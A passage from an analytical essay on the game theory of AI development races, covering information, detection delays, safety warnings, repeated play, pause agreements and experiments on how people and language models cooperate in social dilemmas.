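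Now suppose L is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and each firm can find out which for free. Assume that the firms hold back whenever restraint is each one's best reply to the other's restraint. If neither finds out, both act on the average of 2.5, hold back and get 3. If both find out, they race when L is 1 and hold back when it is 4, which gives them 0 half the time and 3 the other half. If only A finds out, A races alone when L is 1 and gets 4, while B gets −1. These are the average payoffs:

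| | B stays ignorant | B finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A stays ignorant | 3, 3 | 1, 3.5 |
| A finds out | 3.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Studying the danger is each firm's dominant choice, so two loyal advisors will both recommend it. This makes the decision a prisoner's dilemma, because when both firms study the danger, each loses 1.5 points on average compared with what it would have had if neither had studied it.

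With other numbers, the research helps both firms. If L is equally likely to be 0 or 3, uninformed firms act on the average of 1.5, so they race and get −0.5 on average. Informed firms still race when L is 0 and get 1, but they can hold back when L is 3 and get 3, for an average of 2. Accurate research is therefore most useful to firms that currently believe the danger is too small to justify restraint, and most harmful to firms that are holding back because of a fear that may prove exaggerated.

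### Learning how capable a rival is

A firm also wants to know what its rivals intend to do and how much progress they have made. Rivals' intentions don't affect the firm's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but they determine it in the stag hunt. Rivals' progress matters because the firm can use it to estimate how much it could gain by cutting corners.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the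 enmity between teams.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give the following results:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither team's capability has an even chance of winning. If it lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it gains nothing. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so a weak team takes large risks. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of only 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster.

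Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams who know nothing are always at least as safe as better-informed teams, but that public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public.

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

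e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, because cutting safety would hardly change who wins, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are decisive and enmity is high. In their main illustration, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. They also found that risk is higher if the loser's work can cause a disaster too, as it can when both sides run dangerous tests during the race.

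Their historical examples make the two effects plausible but don't measure them. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was narrowly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme he had allowed to drift. In the race for long-range missiles, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the United States built faster, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This second case involved false information, which a truthful and well-informed advisor could have corrected. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

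An advisor who knows how decisive a lead is can predict whether publishing capabilities would make the race safer. But the firm it advises may have other interests. It may want to publish a large lead to discourage its rival, but prefer secrecy if it is barely ahead.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In these models each side chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh instead studied a race between two firms, each of which advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster could end all profits permanently. The risk depends only on the technology of the firm in front and disappears once both firms have stopped.

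A firm whose rival has stopped should continue as long as

growth rate of its profits from continuing > rate of disaster.

If another month of development would permanently raise profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, the firm should continue, but it should stop if the risk is 4%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the risk never falls as technology advances, and that the growth rate of profits and the risk eventually cross.

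Suppose first that each firm immediately sees when the other stops. The race then ends no later than the point where a firm tied with its rival would want to stop if the rival did too. Once the firms reach that point, A can end the race by stopping, because it knows that B will see this and then prefer to stop as well. Immediate visibility therefore removes the joint-racing equilibrium of the simple stag hunt, which existed because neither firm could show the other that it had stopped.

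The race also continues at least until a firm would want to stop if its rival had never started. In one example, with time measured in years, the disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. The two limits are then about 1.9 and 3.5 years, and the chance that a disaster has already happened is about 44% at the first and 78% at the second. Perfect visibility can therefore stop a race from going on forever and still leave it extremely dangerous.

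Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In their main example, the disaster rate is constant at 1 a year, so a year of racing has a 63% chance of ending in disaster. The interest rate is 10%. If both firms stop now, each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, they are worth only 1.18 times that profit. If one firm stops and its rival never learns of it and keeps racing, the stopped firm's future profits are worth 0.74 times its current annual profit.

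If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, stopping alone is worth less than racing forever. Racing forever and stopping together are then both equilibria. With a shorter delay, every equilibrium eventually ends the race. But each firm would like to stop second, because it gains on its rival until it learns that the rival has stopped. The firms may therefore race past the point where both would prefer to stop. Once detection is fast enough, halving the delay roughly halves the upper limit on how far past that point they race.

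Delays in a real AI race could be long, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a later model of AI races in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could shorten such delays if they reported what they saw to other companies.

### Why faster detection can first make things worse

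So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms may either stop together at once or race forever.
- With high trust, racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and it becomes less likely as trust grows.

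The boundaries between these zones depend on how quickly firms detect a stop. Suppose trust is about 8%, which is enough to matter only because racing is so dangerous in this example. The table gives a firm's expected future profits as multiples of its current annual profit. The first two payoff columns assume a rational rival stops now, and the last two assume it races until it sees the firm stop.

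| Average delay | Stop now, with a rational rival | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three years, waiting for confirmation is so dangerous that a firm prefers to stop at an agreed time (1.51 against 1.46). But neither firm wants to stop first, so racing forever is also an equilibrium. With a delay of one year, waiting becomes attractive, so each firm waits for the other, neither stops, and disaster is certain. With a delay of three months, stopping first beats racing forever, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most 56%.

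Improving the monitoring can thus make an agreement to stop together fail before the monitoring is good enough to make stopping first worthwhile. In the first row, a loyal advisor would recommend stopping if the firms had agreed on a time. In the second, it would recommend waiting, even though it learns about the rival sooner. This reversal requires doubt about whether the rival is rational, and if both firms know that both are rational, faster detection only helps.

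Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after both firms have stopped, for example because the AI they have already built might cause a disaster at any time. A firm then stops only if the growth rate of its profits is at most

increase in the disaster rate / (interest rate + disaster rate).

Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year, the interest rate is 10%, and another year of progress would raise the disaster rate by 0.05. If the disaster rate is now 0.1, the right-hand side is 25%, which exceeds the growth in profits, so the firm should stop. If the rate is now 0.9, the right-hand side is only 5%, so the firm should continue. Firms that learn the danger is already high may therefore race for longer, because they have less to lose. An honest warning of high danger could then have the opposite effect from the one in the stag hunt.

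All these results assume that a firm that stops can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming might lead them to stop sooner, but might also sustain races beyond the limit in these results. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced are reversible.

### Warnings that reveal progress

A company that discovers a danger may reveal its own progress by warning others about it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders repair the software, but also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies when a warning like this leads a rival to speed up.

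In Ding's model, laboratory A may find verifiable evidence of a danger. A may also be advanced, meaning it has a valuable lead that laboratory B could still challenge. B can't see whether A is advanced, but knows that a laboratory with such evidence is advanced with probability q. Proof of the danger makes speeding up less attractive to B, while signs that A is advanced make it more attractive. If A warns B, B gains by speeding up only if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is above u.

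Let q be 0.6 and u be 0.4. A gains 1.4 points from issuing a warning but loses an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 5 points for reporting. If B speeds up, A loses 2 points when it is advanced and 1 point when it isn't.

If B never responded to warnings, both types of laboratory would report equally often. B would then think A was advanced with probability 0.6 and would want to speed up. If B always responded, advanced laboratories would never report, since they would lose 2 points to gain 1.4. B would then know that A wasn't advanced and would have no reason to respond. So in equilibrium, B responds only some of the time.

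Ding shows that B speeds up with certainty if A's benefit is at least

2 + (1 − q)u(2 − 1)/(q − u) = 2.8.

With a smaller benefit, the probability is the benefit divided by 2.8, so here it is 1.4/2.8 = 0.5. Among laboratories that have found a danger, 8% of the advanced ones and 18% of the others then issue a warning. A laboratory that warns therefore has a 0.4 probability of being advanced, which leaves B indifferent.

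If a government raises the benefit of reporting from 1.4 to 2.1, advanced laboratories report 12% of the time and the others 27%, so there are 50% more warnings. But B now speeds up after 75% of them. The probability that a laboratory issuing a warning is advanced remains 0.4, so an official who studied only the published warnings would not notice that the race had intensified.

Ding proves that if laboratory A's only reward for warning laboratory B is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt A, voluntary warnings still reduce the overall chance of an accident, even though some make B speed up. Reporting is a burden on A and weakens its competitive position, so A warns only if the warning lowers the risk more than B's speeding up raises it. An advisor loyal to A can recommend such a warning without asking A to sacrifice anything for the public.

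An outside reward for warning can break this guarantee. Suppose A would lose 20 points in an accident, a warning lowers the probability of one by 2 percentage points, and B raises it by 5 percentage points if it speeds up. Without a reward, A gains 0.4 points from warning, and B speeds up after about 14% of warnings, so each warning lowers the probability of an accident by about 1.3 percentage points on average. With a reward of 1 point, A gains 1.4 points from warning, and B speeds up after 50% of warnings. B then adds 2.5 percentage points of risk on average, more than the 2 that the warning removes. The safest reward in this example is 0.16 points.

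A confidential channel works better. Suppose A can also report privately to fewer defenders, which lowers the accident risk by 1.5 points instead of 2, for the same 1-point reward. Some advanced laboratories switch to the private channel, and B speeds up after only 5% of public warnings. If B sped up more often, all the advanced laboratories would report privately, and B would have no reason to speed up after a public warning.

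Ding does not test the model directly, and public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic also published test results for its AI model, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone. But companies do react to signs of progress elsewhere. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough.

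### How people respond when they can see the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can watch a rival's progress. The 338 participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or each company got 50 if they tied.

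Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback that would wipe out the winner's earnings. This risk was highest for a participant who always chose unsafe development, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect about 7 points each, compared with about 59 each for two who always chose safe development.

The researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The strongest predictor was the rival's last move. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.9.

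People who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than people who were ahead. This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and it applied to participants who had just played safe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

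Every participant could see the rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk, so we can't tell from the results whether hiding this information would have made people more careful. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike an AI disaster that harms everyone. Still, if a client responds like these participants, an advisor who reports both the danger and the rival's latest move should expect the rival's move to influence the client more. AI advisors may themselves respond differently from people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put leading language models through the same race and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did.

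## Repeated play, short horizons and a visible end

In that experiment, people could answer a rival's move in the next round. The argument for racing assumed that neither firm could do this.

Suppose instead that the firms face the same table every year, and each sees what the other did the year before. The continuation factor, δ, is the weight a firm puts on the next round relative to this one. It reflects both the firm's impatience and the chance that play ends. If δ is 0.8, a point next year is worth 0.8 points now, and a point the year after is worth 0.64.

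A's advisor could now suggest a plan that game theorists call grim trigger: hold back until B races, then race forever. Suppose B follows the same plan. If A keeps holding back, it gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If A races now, it gets T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example this is 2/4, or one half. If δ is 0.8, holding back is worth 15 points and racing is worth 9, so a loyal advisor should recommend restraint. If δ is 0.3, holding back is worth 4.3 and racing is worth 5.4, so the advisor should still recommend racing.

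After a breach, each firm expects the other to race every year, so its best reply is to carry out the threat and race too. The plan therefore doesn't depend on goodwill or on keeping a promise.

### Why racing forever remains possible

Repetition makes many other outcomes possible. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. Each firm can guarantee itself 1 point a year by always racing. An equilibrium can therefore give both firms 3, but it can also be very unfair. If A races every second year while B always holds back, A averages 4 points and B averages 1.5. B may accept this because the alternative is 1.

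Joint racing also remains an equilibrium, however patient the firms are. If B will race every year whatever A does, A loses a point each time it holds back. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where A's best choice depends on what B will do. The advisor therefore needs to estimate the probability p that B is following grim trigger rather than always racing. With a δ of 0.8, A should try grim trigger if p is at least 1/7, or about 14%. With a δ of 0.6, p must be at least one half, and with a δ of 0.5, it must be 1.

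Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which served as δ. Most participants played many games, each against a new partner. By their fifteenth game, 53% cooperated in the first round if δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 17% if it wasn't. In their first game the figures were 51% and 34%, so people mainly learned not to cooperate when cooperation wasn't an equilibrium.

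But an equilibrium with cooperation often wasn't enough to make players cooperate. Every version with a δ of at least 0.75 had such an equilibrium, yet first-round cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 0% to 87% across these versions. It was high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for a player with little confidence in the partner, as the calculation of p would suggest.

The effect of δ also depended on experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 would raise cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, but from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. AI companies and governments won't have experience of many earlier races, so the first-game estimate may be the better guide.

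Few people in these experiments cooperated unconditionally. Most behaviour fitted one of three strategies: always defecting, grim trigger, or tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Tit for tat punishes a breach less severely than grim trigger, but it lets the players return to cooperation, which could matter to a firm that sometimes misreads its rival's moves.

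### When everyone can see the last round

Suppose both firms know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, racing is dominant because no later round remains in which to punish anyone. Both firms can foresee in the ninth round that they will race in the tenth whatever happens, so holding back earns no reward and they race in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This is backward induction, and it leads two loyal advisors to recommend racing from the start. According to Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, the mathematician John Nash was apparently the first to point this out.

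Reasoning backwards from the last round doesn't work if there is always some chance of another, because no round is then certain to be the last. Not knowing the end date isn't enough to prevent this reasoning. If both firms know that the contest will be over by 2040 at the latest, they can reason backwards from 2040 even if it will probably end sooner.

People don't follow this reasoning all the way. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play up to 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. In the easy version, a player earned 63 for defecting alone, 51 for joint cooperation, 39 for joint defection and 22 for cooperating alone. The hard version raised the payoff for defecting alone to 87 and lowered the payoff for cooperating alone to 5. The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated.

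| Game | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

With practice, most students settled on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperated as long as their partner did, then defected from some chosen round onwards. Cooperation then unravelled slowly from the last round backwards. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games of this version, some cooperation survived in the early rounds, though it was still declining.

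In the easy eight-round game, a loyal advisor who knew how these students behaved would have told them to delay defection. The researchers estimated that the best plan was to start defecting in round 7 or 8 of the first game, and in round 5 or 6 of the last. In the hard eight-round game, defecting from the first round was best throughout. So honest advice can recommend cooperating for a while even when the end is visible, if the rival is unlikely to reason backward from the last round to the first.

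Players can also change the last round. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies schemes in which players put down a deposit that they can get back. The deposit must be at least as large as the temptation to defect in the final round, however patient the players are and however long they play. In the running example, slightly more than 2 points would be enough. But if the last round of an AI race decides who wins for good, the temptation is the whole prize, and few firms could afford a deposit that large.

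### How AI could shorten the horizon

Rapid progress in AI could bring such a last round closer, because one side might gain a lead that nobody can ever overcome, or a disaster might end the contest for everyone. Let h be the yearly rate at which the contest ends for good, r the yearly rate at which a firm discounts the future, and D the time in years that it takes to detect a breach. A firm that races in secret earns T until its rival notices and P afterwards, so D is in effect the length of a round. The continuation factor is then

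δ = exp(−(r + h)D).

The table assumes that r is 0.05. The last column gives the slowest detection at which δ still reaches one half.

| Yearly rate h | Average time until the contest ends | δ if detection takes 1 year | δ if detection takes 3 months | Slowest detection that supports restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.90 | 0.98 | 6.9 years |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2.8 years |
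| 1 | 1 year | 0.35 | 0.77 | 7.9 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 0.02 | 0.36 | 2.1 months |

If h rises from 0.2 to 1, yearly inspections no longer support restraint, but inspections that reveal a breach within three months still do. A firm that expects the contest to end soon can therefore still have reason to hold back, but only if it would find out about a breach well before the end.

An advisor that ignores the horizon can wrongly recommend cooperation. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which older AI models played prisoner's dilemmas with random endings. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini quickly switched to defecting. OpenAI's model mentioned the horizon only about 30% of the time, kept cooperating and did very badly. A 75% chance of ending means δ is at most 0.25, so with the running example's payoffs, a loyal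 advisor should have recommended defecting.

The formula also assumes each year's payoffs stay the same, but danger may build up over a race. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, only the growing risk of a setback made the race a social dilemma. When the maximum risk was 10%, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who were always safe, so they faced no dilemma.

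### What a decisive lead adds

In the formula, the firms' choices don't affect how likely the contest is to end, and neither firm gains anything when it does. Cooperation is harder to sustain if racing is the way to win. Suppose the contest ends only if a firm races, in which case it ends at a rate of 1 a year, and the winner then gets a prize of W points while the loser gets nothing more. If the payoffs in the original table are points per year and r is 0.05, permanent joint restraint is worth 3/0.05 = 60 points to each firm.

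Suppose A races in secret for a year before B notices and joins in, after which each has an even chance of winning. A can expect about 3.4 + 0.79W points, where W is the value of the prize, so racing is better for A than restraint if the prize is worth more than about 72. If B notices after three months, the prize must be worth more than about 99, and if B notices at once, more than 124. Above 124, each firm does better on average in an open race than under permanent restraint, so monitoring cannot deter racing.

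*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is less likely to produce a decisive advantage than its advocates generally believe. A rival might catch up by stealing the leader's model, and countries that feared domination might turn to sabotage or military attack. These are good reasons to lower W, though sabotage and war would not make the race safer.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements relying only on verification would become unstable if a brief breach could win a decisive advantage. But if inspectors could check compliance almost in real time, the cheating side would have to succeed extremely quickly, perhaps within hours.

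### Does faster detection make people cooperate?

Friedman and Oprea tested the effect of reaction time. Pairs of students played prisoner's dilemmas for 60 seconds, and everyone could see how much time was left. When players could switch moves at any moment and saw each other's switches immediately, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When the minute consisted of eight rounds, cooperation was less than half as common, and when players made a single choice, it almost vanished. With 60 one-second rounds, cooperation came close to the level reached with instant reactions.

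The size of the possible losses can explain these differences. Backward induction can't, because it predicts defection in all the versions with separate rounds. With the payoffs of the running example, a firm that holds back too long loses at most 3 points in total compared with the best possible timing. A firm that races too early gains 2 points once, then gives up 2 points in every later round in which its rival would have kept cooperating. As the rounds get shorter and more numerous, the loss from holding back too long becomes trivial, while the loss from racing too early stays large.

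This is encouraging evidence for fast verification, but the students could see every move perfectly, and nobody could win the game for good in the first few seconds. Companies and states can hide what they do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can either keep pace with progress in safety or race ahead of it, and whose internal progress stays hidden for a fixed delay. The threat of racing forever can keep both firms at the safe pace, but not if racing ahead is only slightly dangerous, however short the delay. At intermediate levels of danger, the threat works only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. If the danger is high, the firms can keep to the safe pace with any delay. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, whereas in the earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh it is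 an equilibrium only at long delays.

### Agreements that become harder to keep

The time available to respond to a breach may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. At first, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Its progress would slow as the gap closed, because it would have less to learn from the leader's more advanced technology. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, which speeds up research. Catching up would take only 8.6 months if the secret work started one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspections that take ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but not a year later.

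Gan then asks how much monitoring the countries need. A country that cheats gets T unless it is caught in time, in which case both countries race and it gets P. A country gains nothing by cheating if the probability of being caught in time is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as in the condition for δ. In Gan's example, T is 3.2, R is 2.5 and P is 1, so a 32% chance is enough. With the payoffs of the running example, the chance would have to be at least 50%.

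As the time to respond shrinks, the countries must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep that probability at 32%. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 points it gains from a joint pause. In the example, the cost reaches 1.5 points after 18.9 months, when catching up takes 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain one at all. At the original cost, a verified commitment by both sides to do the same safety research would extend the pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

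These dates illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence about their real values. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the model's simulation, a country that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first if it resumes work after 36 months as planned. With a 32% chance of being caught, a country that cheats also has a 68% chance of getting away with it. A government might find that risk intolerable even if cheating leaves the cheater worse off on average.

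Gan discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The fixed restart date gives the agreement a visible end. If both countries will race from January 2040 whatever happens, neither can punish a breach in December 2039 by going back to racing. Backward induction could then undo the whole pause. However, a country that is behind would gain little from cheating so late, because it would have no time to overtake the leader before the restart. The leader might still be tempted to extend its lead. Advisors to both countries could more easily recommend restraint if the restart depended on agreed safety results rather than on a fixed date, and if the countries kept inspecting each other afterwards.

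## Cooperation that depends on imperfect reasoning

In the experiments where students knew which round was last, they earned more than players who reasoned perfectly would have, because they followed backward induction for only a few steps. Advisors who followed it all the way might destroy the remaining cooperation, depending on why the players were cooperating. Economists have offered three explanations, and better advice would have a different effect under each.

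### Firms that settle for almost the best payoff

Suppose the two firms play the running example for exactly 100 rounds and both follow grim trigger. Each earns 300 points. A's best plan against this rival is to hold back for 99 rounds and race in the last, which earns 302. The extra 2 points average 0.02 a round, and A might not bother with them.

The economist Roy Radner (1980) studied firms like this in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*. In an approximate equilibrium, each player earns within some small amount, ε, of the most it could earn given what the others do. Both players using grim trigger is an approximate equilibrium of the 100-round game if ε is at least 0.02 points a round.

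A firm might instead compare the gain with the number of rounds left. Suppose each firm ignores gains of up to 0.1 points per remaining round. A gain of 2 points is small enough to ignore with 20 rounds left, but not with 19. Both firms can then hold back through round 81 and race for the last 19 rounds. In a contest of 1,000 rounds, they would still race only in the last 19.

A perfectly rational advisor would point out the 2 points a firm could gain by racing in round 100. If both firms race in that round, each ends with 298. Backward induction then leads them to race in every earlier round too, so each ends with 100 points instead of 300.

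Whether cooperation survives depends on why A ignored the 2 points. If its managers didn't want to spend a week looking for the best plan, a free advisor removes that obstacle to defection. If, instead, the board would rather lose 2 points than end a long partnership with a breach, the payoff table omits something the board cares about, and a loyal advisor should recommend holding back to the end. But a willingness to accept small losses offers little protection if racing in the last round could win the whole contest for good.

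### Firms that cannot count to the last round

In *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Abraham Neyman (1985) modelled players as simple machines, each with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the rival's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for holding back and one for racing.

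A machine that races only in round 100 has to distinguish that round from the 99 before it. Every round looks the same while both firms hold back, so the machine can keep count only by entering a new state each round, which takes 100 states. A machine with 99 states could start racing in round 99, but it would earn 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300 points, no more than it gets by holding back throughout. So if neither firm can use more than 99 states, both playing grim trigger is an exact equilibrium. Neyman also showed that almost complete cooperation is possible in long games even when the machines have enough states to count to the end, as long as they don't have too many.

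Some language models seem to be limited in a similar way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but neither it nor any of the smaller models reasoned backwards from a known last round.

An advisor who tracks the rounds can remove this limit, and both firms may end up worse off. But a loyal advisor might instead tell A to keep the limit. Suppose A hands its decisions to a machine that follows grim trigger and can't count rounds, B can inspect the machine, and A can't replace it later. B's best reply is to hold back for 99 rounds and race in the last. A then earns 297 points, compared with 100 if both firms reasoned backwards from the end.

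### Firms that might be committed to reciprocity

The third explanation applies even to players who calculate perfectly. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson (1982) supposed that one player might be committed to tit for tat. Even a small chance of this can make cooperation worthwhile.

The calculation is easier with grim trigger. Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance that B is committed to grim trigger and a 99% chance that B is a perfect calculator. Even if A expected a calculating B to race from the start, A could hold back in the first round to find out which kind of firm it faced. A would lose 1 point if B was calculating. If B was committed, A could earn 302 points instead of the 104 it would get by racing throughout. On average, A would gain about 1 point by holding back in the first round.

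A calculating B can foresee this. If B races, it reveals that it isn't committed, and A will race in every later round. B therefore does better to imitate a committed firm for most of the contest. Working backwards from the last round gives an equilibrium in which, with 2k + 1 rounds left, both firms hold back for certain if A's probability that B is committed is at least

(3/7)^k.

This threshold is about 0.6% with 13 rounds left and 1.4% with 11 left. A probability of 1% is therefore enough to guarantee cooperation for the first 88 rounds. After that the firms may race in alternate rounds, starting with B in round 89 and A in round 90. A and a calculating B can each expect about 280 points in total. If the contest had 1,000 rounds, they would hold back for certain in the first 988.

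Kreps and his co-authors proved a similar result for tit for tat. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the probability of commitment but not on the length of the game.

A's advisor can reason perfectly, truthfully say that B is almost certainly a calculating rival, and still recommend holding back. But better information can end the cooperation. If it becomes common knowledge that B isn't committed, both firms will race from the first round. The same would happen if everyone knew that every firm followed a loyal advisor who calculated perfectly, because no firm could then pass for a committed one. B's advisor should therefore recommend keeping B's strategy private or making a real commitment that A can check.

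### Language models that reason before they choose

Several experiments have tested whether language models cooperate less when they reason more. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play one round of a public goods game in a group of four. Each player could keep 100 points or give them to the group, and all contributions were doubled and divided equally among the four players. A player who gave 100 points therefore got back only 50 from that contribution.

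GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 57.7%. The instructions didn't specify whose interests to serve, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself. In one trial, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may therefore have come from the model adopting a selfish goal rather than understanding the game better.

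Li and Shirado also compared models built for reasoning with similar models that answer directly, again in games played once:

| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
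| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off / on | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The decline was large for the OpenAI and Google models but small for Claude, the only model tested both with and without reasoning. The other comparisons were between different models, which may also differ in their training.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

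However, more reasoning didn't reduce contributions in o3-mini, the only model tested at several reasoning levels. Its average contribution was 9.3 tokens at the low level, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. The results suggest that some reasoning models cooperate poorly in groups, but don't show that reasoning is the cause.

### Newer models

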